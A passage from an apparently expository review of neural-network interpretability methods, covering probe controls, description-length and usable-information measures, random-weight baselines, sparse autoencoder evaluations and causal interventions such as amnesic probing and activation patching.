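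Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random successful state above a random failed one, so chance is 0.5. All 50 main probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position alone therefore doesn't explain their success, though some other shortcut might.

### Description length and usable information

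*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. For example, Alice has a network's states and the correct labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are 16 equally common parts of speech, sending them directly for 10,000 words takes 40,000 bits, or 4 bits per label. A probe that predicts the labels from the states can shorten the message, because a label to which it gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. At a probability of 0.9, that is about 0.15 bits instead of 4.

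Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, so the length of the message must also account for it. In one version of the method, Alice sends the labels in batches. After each batch, both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next batch. A probe that becomes accurate after 500 examples gives a much shorter total message than one that needs 5,000, even if both end at 97% accuracy. Memorising makes the message long, because a control task assigns tags to words at random. Bob can't predict the tag of a word he hasn't met before, so Alice needs the full 4 bits to send it.

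The third approach changes the definition of information. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, started from an example in cryptography. Encrypted messages can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but they are of no use to anyone who lacks the computing power to decrypt them. So the definition should include the reader. Let V be the class of readouts that the reader can use. The usable information that X carries about Y is

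I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cost, in the same −log₂ q bits, that readouts in V can reach with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without it. If V contains all functions, this is ordinary mutual information.

For example, the two coin tosses u(t) and u(t − 1) together contain one bit of Shannon information about their product. If V consists of linear probes that turn a weighted sum into a probability, the usable information is zero, because no such probe does better than giving both answers equal probability. If the state also includes the product, the usable information is one bit. The network that calculated the product has therefore added usable information without adding Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point more generally, that processing can make existing information easier to use without violating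 the data-processing inequality.

Xu and colleagues show that, for suitable classes of readouts, usable information becomes the coefficient of determination, R², the share of a target's variance that a prediction explains. For targets that average zero, R² equals a reservoir's information processing capacity. So two fields arrived at similar measures by asking what a limited readout can get from a state.

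These measures quantify different things. Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary labels for the same words. Description length is the number of bits needed to convey a particular set of labels, so it depends on how many examples there are and how quickly the probe learns. Usable information is what the best readout in a class could achieve on the whole distribution, and a probe trained on limited data can only estimate it.

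All of them date from 2019 and 2020, and recent surveys treat them as routine precautions. Barez and colleagues tell researchers to report results on control tasks, to use the simplest probe that will do unless they can justify a more complex one, and to repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They value description length because it measures how easily a property can be extracted, not just whether it can be. In their view, probes can establish that information is present, compare layers or suggest hypotheses. They consider it a mistake to infer from low accuracy that a property is absent, or to claim a mechanistic understanding from probes alone, even with these precautions.

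### What a controlled probe establishes

A probe that does well on held-out data, with controls for the likely shortcuts, shows that information about a property is present in a form that a stated class of readouts can extract. This result is relative to that class and to the other choices in the experiment. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature and data set.

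Their example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a stone of the player about to move or of the opponent reached 99% accuracy in the fourth layer. Linear probes for whether the stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, which taken alone might suggest that the model represented the board nonlinearly or poorly.

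The two questions are closely related, because a stone is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. With each answer written as +1 or −1, the stone's colour is the product of its ownership and the colour of the player to move. A linear readout can't form that product, for the same reason that it couldn't multiply two coin tosses. This limit made it more informative here than a small nonlinear probe, which could have recovered the colours from the ownership and the turn but would not have shown which of the two descriptions the model's states follow more directly.

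Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing the class of probe to suit the research question. A researcher who only wants to know whether a property can be predicted may use any probe. If the question is whether later parts of the network could use the information, the probe should resemble those parts. Linear probes are common, but most transformations between layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe may underestimate what the next layer can extract.

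Even a well-chosen class of probes shows only what information the network could use. *Representation in large language models* compares an internal state to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available where it was printed. Someone finding their way around the city uses only the information about the streets. To find out whether a network uses the information a probe has detected, a researcher has to change the network's states and observe the effect on its behaviour.

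Comparing layers can show something about the computation itself. If linear probes fail on one layer and succeed on a later one computed from it, the network must have done something nonlinear in between, because a linear step can't make new properties linearly decodable. In ResNet-50, the same kind of readout became much more accurate over sixteen blocks of layers. The blocks can't have added information, so they must have changed its form. The comparison doesn't show how they did so or whether training was responsible. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) proved in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that a wide enough layer with random weights can also make two classes linearly separable.

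## What do probes find in networks with random weights?

Researchers can test the comparison between probes and reservoir readouts directly with a randomised control, in which they train the same probes on a network with the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, then compare the results. The random network is close to a reservoir because its weights are fixed and haven't been fitted to any task. If a probe does just as well on the random network, the probe's success on the trained network is not evidence of learning.

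### Sentence encoders without training

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one list of numbers, which a classifier can then use. Most encoders start from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent single words and come from earlier training on large amounts of text. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, asked how much the encoder's own training adds to these embeddings. They built three encoders with random weights on top of the same pretrained embeddings:

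- The random projection multiplies each word's embedding by a random matrix, then takes the average or the maximum over all the words. It ignores word order.
- The random LSTM is an untrained copy of a standard recurrent network, which reads the sentence in both directions.
- The echo state network is a reservoir that also reads in both directions.

Each random encoder produced 4,096 numbers per sentence, and training changed only a linear classifier on top. Wieting and Kiela compared these encoders with two trained ones. SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict the sentences before and after a given one. InferSent was trained on labelled sentence pairs to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Wieting and Kiela trained their own version of InferSent on the same word embeddings that the random encoders used.

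The table gives accuracies in per cent, except for relatedness and similarity, where the scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Best random encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (MR) | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Sentiment (SST2) | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| Product reviews | 80.0 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Opinion polarity | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Subjectivity | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
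| Question type | 88.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| Paraphrase | 74.1 | 76.4 | 73.2 |
| Entailment | 83.1 | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Relatedness | 86.1 | 88.5 | 85.8 |
| Similarity | 74.4 | 77.3 | 68.9 |

The best random encoder for each task was on average 1.7 points behind InferSent and 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought. Picking the best of three for each task favours the random encoders only slightly, since the echo state network alone would be 1.8 points behind InferSent. The lead over SkipThought is less reliable because it comes from entailment and similarity, and SkipThought is ahead by about 0.6 points on the other eight tasks. SkipThought also used older word embeddings, and Wieting and Kiela suspect it would do much better with newer ones. They add that the echo state network had more settings to tune than the other random encoders, which probably explains why it was usually the best of them.

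The word embeddings mattered more than the encoder's training. When Wieting and Kiela replaced them with random vectors, the random projection and random LSTM lost 5.4 points on average, about three times InferSent's lead. Even then, a classifier using a random projection of random word vectors correctly identified whether a sentence was subjective 86.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A random vector still identifies its word, so the classifier can learn from the labels which words tend to express opinions.

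Testing an untrained network can also expose a flaw in an evaluation. InferSent's originally published score for product reviews was 86.3%, about three points higher than in the table. That version padded shorter sentences with zeros and included those zeros when taking the maximum, which replaced negative values with zeros for some sentences. Because of how the software grouped sentences, 82% of the affected product reviews were positive, so the classifier could use the zeros as evidence of a positive review. The same treatment raised the random LSTM's score from 78.7% to 84.0%, and that gain could not have come from training.

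### What random encoders keep and lose

Wieting and Kiela then ran ten probing tasks on the same encoders to see which sentence properties a classifier could recover, and six of the tasks show the pattern.

| Property | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Length | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
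| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses swapped | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| A noun or verb replaced | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

The random encoders did well when the presence of certain words was enough to give the answer, as with tense, which usually shows in the verb. The random projection can't detect swapped words because it ignores word order. The echo state network detected them better than InferSent did, so its random recurrent connections kept some information about word order that a classifier could use. No random encoder could detect when a noun or verb had been replaced with an unsuitable one, and the trained encoders were only slightly better than chance.

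These differences are barely visible in the ten tasks of the first table. Wieting and Kiela conclude that those tasks don't measure much of what training adds. They recommend comparing any new encoder with a random projection of the same size or with an untrained copy of itself.

How well a random network does, however, depends on how its weights are chosen. The random LSTM averaged 81.8 over the ten tasks when its weights came from a narrow range around zero, but only 69.4 when they came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The usefulness of a reservoir also depends on the strength of its connections. A researcher who picks a bad random network as the control will overestimate the effect of training.

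### A test against a hundred random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict what was in the photographs. The analyses tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some points passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, and describes a test for catching such cases.

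The test needs a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher computes it for the trained network, then randomises the weights B times, trains new probes each time and computes the score again. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one)/(B + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for B = 100. If four of the 100 random networks match or beat it, p is 5/101, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If five do, p is about 0.06 and the result is not significant.

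The first experiment used BERT, the early language model from the last section, and film reviews labelled as positive or negative. For each layer, a linear probe predicted the labels of 1,000 sentences from the layer's average state. Every probe did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Training may still have helped, because the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers and a test on 1,000 sentences could miss a small gain.

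The second experiment did the same for parts of speech, with 500 sentences. Here the middle layers did beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat a simple guess. The other layers did not beat the random networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, those layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. A probe can also learn the usual part of speech of each common word from its training labels, much as it memorises the random tags of a control task.

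Testing many layers raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study, on a smaller scale. The simplest correction for twelve layers is to divide the threshold of 0.05 by twelve. A comparison with 100 random networks can't produce a p-value that small, so this correction would require at least 239.

The third experiment, like the research on latitude and longitude in LLaMA 2, used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places. The probes read the average state of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, over the tokens of each place's name. This time the 100 random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the transformer blocks, the layers that process the embeddings, had random weights. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, so the embeddings already contained rough information about location. Probes on the output of the random blocks reached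 only about 0.38. Those on the trained blocks did slightly better than those on the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was statistically clear, with a Z of about 25.

Z measures how far the trained network's score is above the random networks' average, in units of the random networks' standard deviation. A Z of 25 makes luck an implausible explanation, but the gain can still be small. For example, if the random networks' R² had a standard deviation of only 0.002, a gain of 0.05 would give a Z of 25. Reports should therefore give the gain as well as Z.

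The experiment also limits what "owed to training" can mean. Pythia's embeddings are also trained, and a random embedding table would not contain a map. The network must still supply the longitudes of cities that a probe has never seen, but in Pythia-160m most of that information is in the embedding table, and the computation in the blocks adds little that a linear probe can read. A control that also randomised the embeddings would show that the whole map depends on training, but not where in the model it is.

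### Dictionaries of features in random transformers

Probes are not the only method that gives results on random networks. Even causal abstraction can match an algorithm to one if the map is flexible enough. The best-known case concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find out what a network represents without choosing the properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

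x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

For any state, nearly all the numbers z₁, …, zₘ are zero. Each one is a linear readout of x with a cut-off that sets small values to zero, so the autoencoder amounts to thousands of readouts trained together without labels. Researchers call the readouts and their directions features, and hope that each stands for one concept in the network.

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each. In one version, they replaced each set of weights with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third used the model's weights from before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random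 vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different embedding each time.

They scored the features with a standard automated method. A large language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of what the feature responds to. The model then receives other passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

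For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the states of trained and randomised models about equally well. In the smallest models, the randomised versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

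Examples of the features suggest that this happens because a random network passes on the identity of each token, which the autoencoder then recovers. In a randomised Pythia-6.9b with trained embeddings, one feature responded to the token "lat", whether it came from "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname "Dovlatov". Others responded to "small" and "tasks".

Heap and colleagues use a simplified model to show that random weights can preserve such structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries and the columns of D are the directions of the features. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder may still find the features. In other simulations, a small random network with a nonlinear step seemed to make its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in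 real transformers.

### What the average score missed

Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, accepted the result but argued that the scoring method explained much of it. A feature that responds to a single token is the easiest kind to explain, because "activates on this token" describes it completely and a language model can easily apply that description. One commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had already run a similar control. In that study, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, researchers shuffled the weights of a one-layer language model and found many single-token features. The remaining features responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

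Heap and colleagues' own data support the commenters' explanation. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised ones it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, which was not the pattern in its randomised versions. Training therefore made a difference that the average score did not show. The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but Heap and colleagues later changed the title to say that the metrics were at fault.

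Lin, Sondhi and Qi looked for a better measure in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026). They measured how strongly each position in the text influences a feature and took the entropy of that distribution. A feature that depends only on the current token scores zero, and one that depends equally on 16 positions scores 4 bits. When they paired a context-dependent feature with a token-dependent one, the context-dependent feature scored higher in 73–84% of pairs. They also examined features that researchers use to stop people from tricking a model into harmful answers. Most of the effective ones responded to position in the text rather than harmful intent.

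Some methods do clearly separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the dimensions of a model's states, without an autoencoder. Its average detection scores were 0.76–0.84 for three trained models and 0.60–0.68 for random copies of them, where 0.5 is chance. None of 175 concepts reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random copies of two models, and 11 did in the random copy of the third, Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

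Small differences between automated scores may also have little to do with the network. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the sample of examples, the language model that writes the explanations and the wording of those explanations. These choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than autoencoder size did.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomise the tool used to study it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at or near random values. The least constrained version, which let each feature's direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point, nearly matched a fully trained autoencoder. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69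 against 0.72 when a probe had to recognise a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's factual answers.

But this version is far from random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction of length 1 can then have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point. That leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

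Results were more mixed in the stricter versions, which kept the random parts completely fixed. One design of autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the states when fully trained, but only 58% with random directions and 60% with random readouts. For another design, editing scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 with random directions. Scores for recognising concepts from a single feature barely fell, and in one setting random directions matched the trained ones at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

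Their experiment addresses a different question from Heap and colleagues'. A good score with a random dictionary means that the score can't be used to determine whether the autoencoder found the network's own features. It isn't evidence that the network learned nothing, because Gemma's weights were trained throughout.

### Reading the gain over a random network

When a probe succeeds on a random network, the input must have contained the information. The embeddings may already have held it in a form the probe could use, but the architecture can also help. In detecting swapped words, the random projection scored 49.8%, the echo state network 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%. The 13-point gap between the first two comes from random recurrent connections. Training can explain at most part of SkipThought's further 6.5-point gain, because SkipThought also has a different architecture and different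 embeddings. Probing the embeddings as well as the randomised network, as in the experiment on places, helps to separate these contributions.

The gain from training the network also depends on how much data the probe has. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) compared trained LSTMs with an untrained one on parts of speech and a more detailed set of grammatical tags. The best trained models were only a few points better when the probe had all the available labels, but the untrained network fell far behind with fewer labels. A probe with many examples can learn the tags of individual words, whereas one with few examples needs a network that already represents similar words similarly. A gain measured at only one training set size may therefore reflect the amount of probe data as much as the network.

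A gain can also be negative. In the same study, probes identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained LSTM than from any trained one. Like a reservoir, the untrained network kept a record of recent inputs, and training seems to have replaced some of that record with grammatical information. A trained network may still use a property when the gain is zero. BERT, for example, could use the words that express sentiment even if a random network preserves them equally well.

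The randomised control compares readouts from a trained network and one with random weights, and can show that training changed what is decodable. It requires no intervention on the trained network and no account of its mechanism. The analogy with liquid state machines, if applied only to a single successful probe, would suggest that readouts can show less than this. However, the control doesn't show how the trained network produces the difference.

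Different controls rule out different explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several controls besides random weights, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the states. A rotation would not help test an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives identical predictions, but it could test whether a finding depends on individual units.

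*PhysSAE* (2026) gives an example from networks that learn to solve the equations of physics. Their states are smooth functions of position and time, and so are most physical quantities, so the two often correlate even when the network has learned nothing about those quantities. Shuffling a quantity's values across positions destroys its smoothness, and every quantity in the data easily passed a test against shuffled values. *PhysSAE* therefore compares each trained network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations, and counts a score only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of their scores. The untrained networks control for smoothness that comes from the architecture, and the networks trained on other equations control for the general effects of learning to solve equations.

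## How can one tell whether a network uses what a probe reads?

The weights of a reservoir's own readout show what the machine uses. If the output is v·x, a weighted sum of the components of the state x, then a component with weight zero has no effect on the output, and raising a component with weight 4 by one unit raises the output by 4. The weights of a probe w·x describe only what the probe does with the state. If w has length 1, moving the state a distance ε along w changes the probe's reading by ε and the network's output by ε(v·w), which is zero when v and w are perpendicular.

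At the last layer of a network with a linear readout, one can calculate v·w. At an earlier layer, all the later layers take the place of v, and they are rarely linear, so researchers change the state and observe the effect on the output. It is difficult to change one property of a state without changing others.

### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that can't help them with their task. They trained sentence encoders on the same kind of task as InferSent, judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For each of three grammatical properties, they built a training set in which the property never varied. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so distinguishing past from present couldn't help the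 encoder. For comparison, they trained the same kind of encoder on the same number of ordinary pairs.

They then froze the encoders and trained probes on sentences with both values of the property. The test sentences contained none of the words that revealed the answer in the probes' training sentences, so memorising words could not help. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for a recurrent encoder that averages its states over the sentence, where guessing would score 50%.

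| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary pairs | Encoder trained on pairs with one fixed value |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the encoders started from random embeddings and trained on the full data, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random embeddings, encoders trained on ordinary pairs and on past-tense pairs scored almost the same, 63.8% and 63.1%.

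Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner test with an artificial task. An encoder received pairs of strings made of the letters a and b and had to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Smaller encoders performed the task equally well but kept less information about the c. A network with spare capacity may therefore preserve parts of its input for no particular purpose, as a random reservoir does.

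High probe accuracy is thus not evidence that a network uses the information the probe reads. But these experiments don't show that an encoder trained on ordinary pairs ignores tense, because tense may help with those pairs.

### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the network's state and measuring how much worse the network performed. The paper studied BERT's final state for each word, which the output layer uses to predict that word.

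If a linear probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, the following step erases what it reads:

x′ = x − (w·x)w.

Now w·x′ is zero for every state. A new probe can usually still find the property along some other direction, so the method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), keeps training new probes and removing their directions until a new linear probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

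Any damage to a state may reduce performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the output layer the correct labels for the removed property and retrained it. If accuracy recovers, the absence of that property is enough to explain the drop.

BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly, which is easy because the input included the words themselves. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

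| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, basic | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
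| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries quite well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end. When they hid each word so that BERT had to infer it from context, removing the information lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. They also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for prediction, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to settle the question.

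The top row of the table is much weaker evidence. BERT's state has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves only 30, and removing the same number at random was almost as harmful. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 74%, compared with 97% for basic parts of speech. Most of the 87-point loss may therefore be unrelated to syntactic relations.

A null result can also mislead. INLP removes only what linear probes can find, so the network may still use a nonlinear encoding of the same property.

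### Collateral damage

Removal can also make a network look as if it used a property that it ignored. Suppose that a classifier predicts a person's profession from a state with two components, m for profession and p for gender, and uses only the sign of m. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, a probe for gender may give weight to both components, for example w = (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction replaces m with

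m′ = 0.64m − 0.48p.

A person with m = 1 and p = 1 now has m′ = 0.16, which is still positive. A person with m = 1 and p = 2 has m′ = −0.32, so the classifier changes its prediction. Its accuracy may drop even though it didn't use gender before the removal, and its output now depends on gender.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can tilt towards m even if p alone predicts gender perfectly. Standard training favours the boundary with the widest margin (the distance to the nearest examples). If m also separates those examples by gender, giving it some weight widens the margin. On real and synthetic data, INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task as the correlation grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because they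 have no tendency to tilt towards m.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP and two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all other states to the average of that class. LEACE is similar and is proven to remove all linear information about the property. Both needed 41 directions for syntactic relations, while INLP used 779. The table gives word prediction accuracy after each kind of removal. Accuracy before removal was again 94%.

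| Property | INLP | As many random directions as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech, basic | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results are not evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE pass this control, because removing the same small number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher. BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. For syntactic relations, the loss is 7–15 points instead of 87. The loss is also uneven. Mean projection for basic parts of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 68 points but didn't change accuracy on verbs.

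Neither method solves the problem of correlated properties. If profession and gender are correlated, the average of m differs between the genders partly because of profession, so the direction between the two averages also reflects profession. A drop in performance may therefore come from a correlated property rather than the one being tested.

### Changing a property instead

Removing a property can also produce a state that no input would cause. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the subject is singular and could have been plural, but it couldn't have lacked grammatical number. A counterfactual intervention instead changes the state from singular to plural, and researchers then check whether the network gives "lock" a higher probability than "locks".

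This is also a more specific test than damaging the state. According to *Representation in large language models*, a system can exploit the information in a state only if its behaviour can depend on that state in a way that fits the content. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is not exploiting its information about streets. A drop in accuracy shows that something in the state mattered, whereas a switch from "locks" to "lock" is what one would expect if the network were using grammatical number.

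*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in BERT on sentences like this one. Each intervention was scored on completeness, how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity, how little it changes others. Here the other property was the number of the nearby noun, "keys". Separate probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, measured both. The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

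In the final layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, a counterfactual method, uses the same classifiers but pushes the state to the other side of their boundaries. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. In layers 1–9, nonlinear counterfactual methods were more reliable than AlterRep, but no method was reliable in every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to the language models Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. Its new method achieves complete changes and is more reliable than three older ones on nearly all of the tests.

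These scores depend on probes that were trained only on unaltered states and may be inaccurate on altered ones. Canby and colleagues think this is a likely reason that removal methods score poorly, since there are no natural examples of a state without grammatical number.

### Matching the probe to what later layers can read

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) takes a stricter form of Ivanova and colleagues' advice to make a probe resemble the parts of the network that read the state. It proposes that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component whose access to information is being studied. This gives a principled way to choose the class of readouts in the definition of usable information.

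They applied the principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head multiplies each word's state by two matrices, K and Q, and calculates a score for every pair of words:

αᵢⱼ = (Krᵢ)·(Qrⱼ),

where rᵢ is the state of word i. A softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much each word draws from the others. The probe has the same form, but Pimentel and colleagues trained its K and Q to make the weights match the sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

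An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe could extract up to 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT, and 82% and 89% of the information from two related models. It could not do so from an untrained transformer. A more restricted probe, with K = Q, recovered only 23 bits, so a probe simpler than the component can underestimate the information available to that component.

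Pimentel and colleagues then put the weights from BERT's own attention heads into the same formula. No single head closely matched the syntax trees. Each head may use part of the tree, or the heads may not use it at all. The principle therefore gives only an upper limit on what a component uses.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer a more ambitious defence of linear probes in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They point out that important parts of a transformer read its state linearly. An attention head multiplies states by fixed matrices to copy information between positions, and the final layer scores every possible next token in the same way.

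Suppose that such a component reads a feature as w·h(c), where h(c) is the state in context c. If two contexts c₁ and c₂ must give the same reading, then

w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0.

The two states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. So the part of the state that affects this reading lies along the same direction in every context, and a linear probe can find it there. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the architecture forces features into fixed linear subspaces.

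The algebra is correct, but the theorem covers only "communicable" features, which by definition a linear readout can recover. It shows where linearly readable features are located, but doesn't show that every feature a network uses is linearly readable.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear final layer with a small neural network. In one run, the transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. In other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Saurez and colleagues take this as support for their view, because a nonlinear final layer no longer requires a linear encoding. But every layer of an ordinary transformer also contains a nonlinear block that reads the state. Attention heads are not entirely linear either, since they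 multiply two states together to determine which words to draw from. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used for this selection may be an exception.

Other evidence suggests that such exceptions occur. Lee and colleagues note that the best-known earlier proofs of linear representation also cover only the last layer. They list several nonlinear encodings in other layers, such as circles for the days of the week in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A linear probe can pick out any one day, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the rest. But the probe's success would not reveal the circle, and pushing the state along the probe's direction would generally move it off the circle instead of to another day.

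Linear probes are thus better justified on a transformer's last layer than elsewhere. Even a perfectly linear feature may go unused. If a component multiplies the state by a matrix M, changes along any direction d with Md = 0 don't affect its output, no matter how well a probe can read along d.

### Patching one run into another

An intervention doesn't have to involve a probe. Activation patching copies part of the network's state from one run into another, so that the inserted value is one that the network really produces. Take a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its hidden layer has three units:

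h₁ = x + y, h₂ = z, h₃ = x + y.

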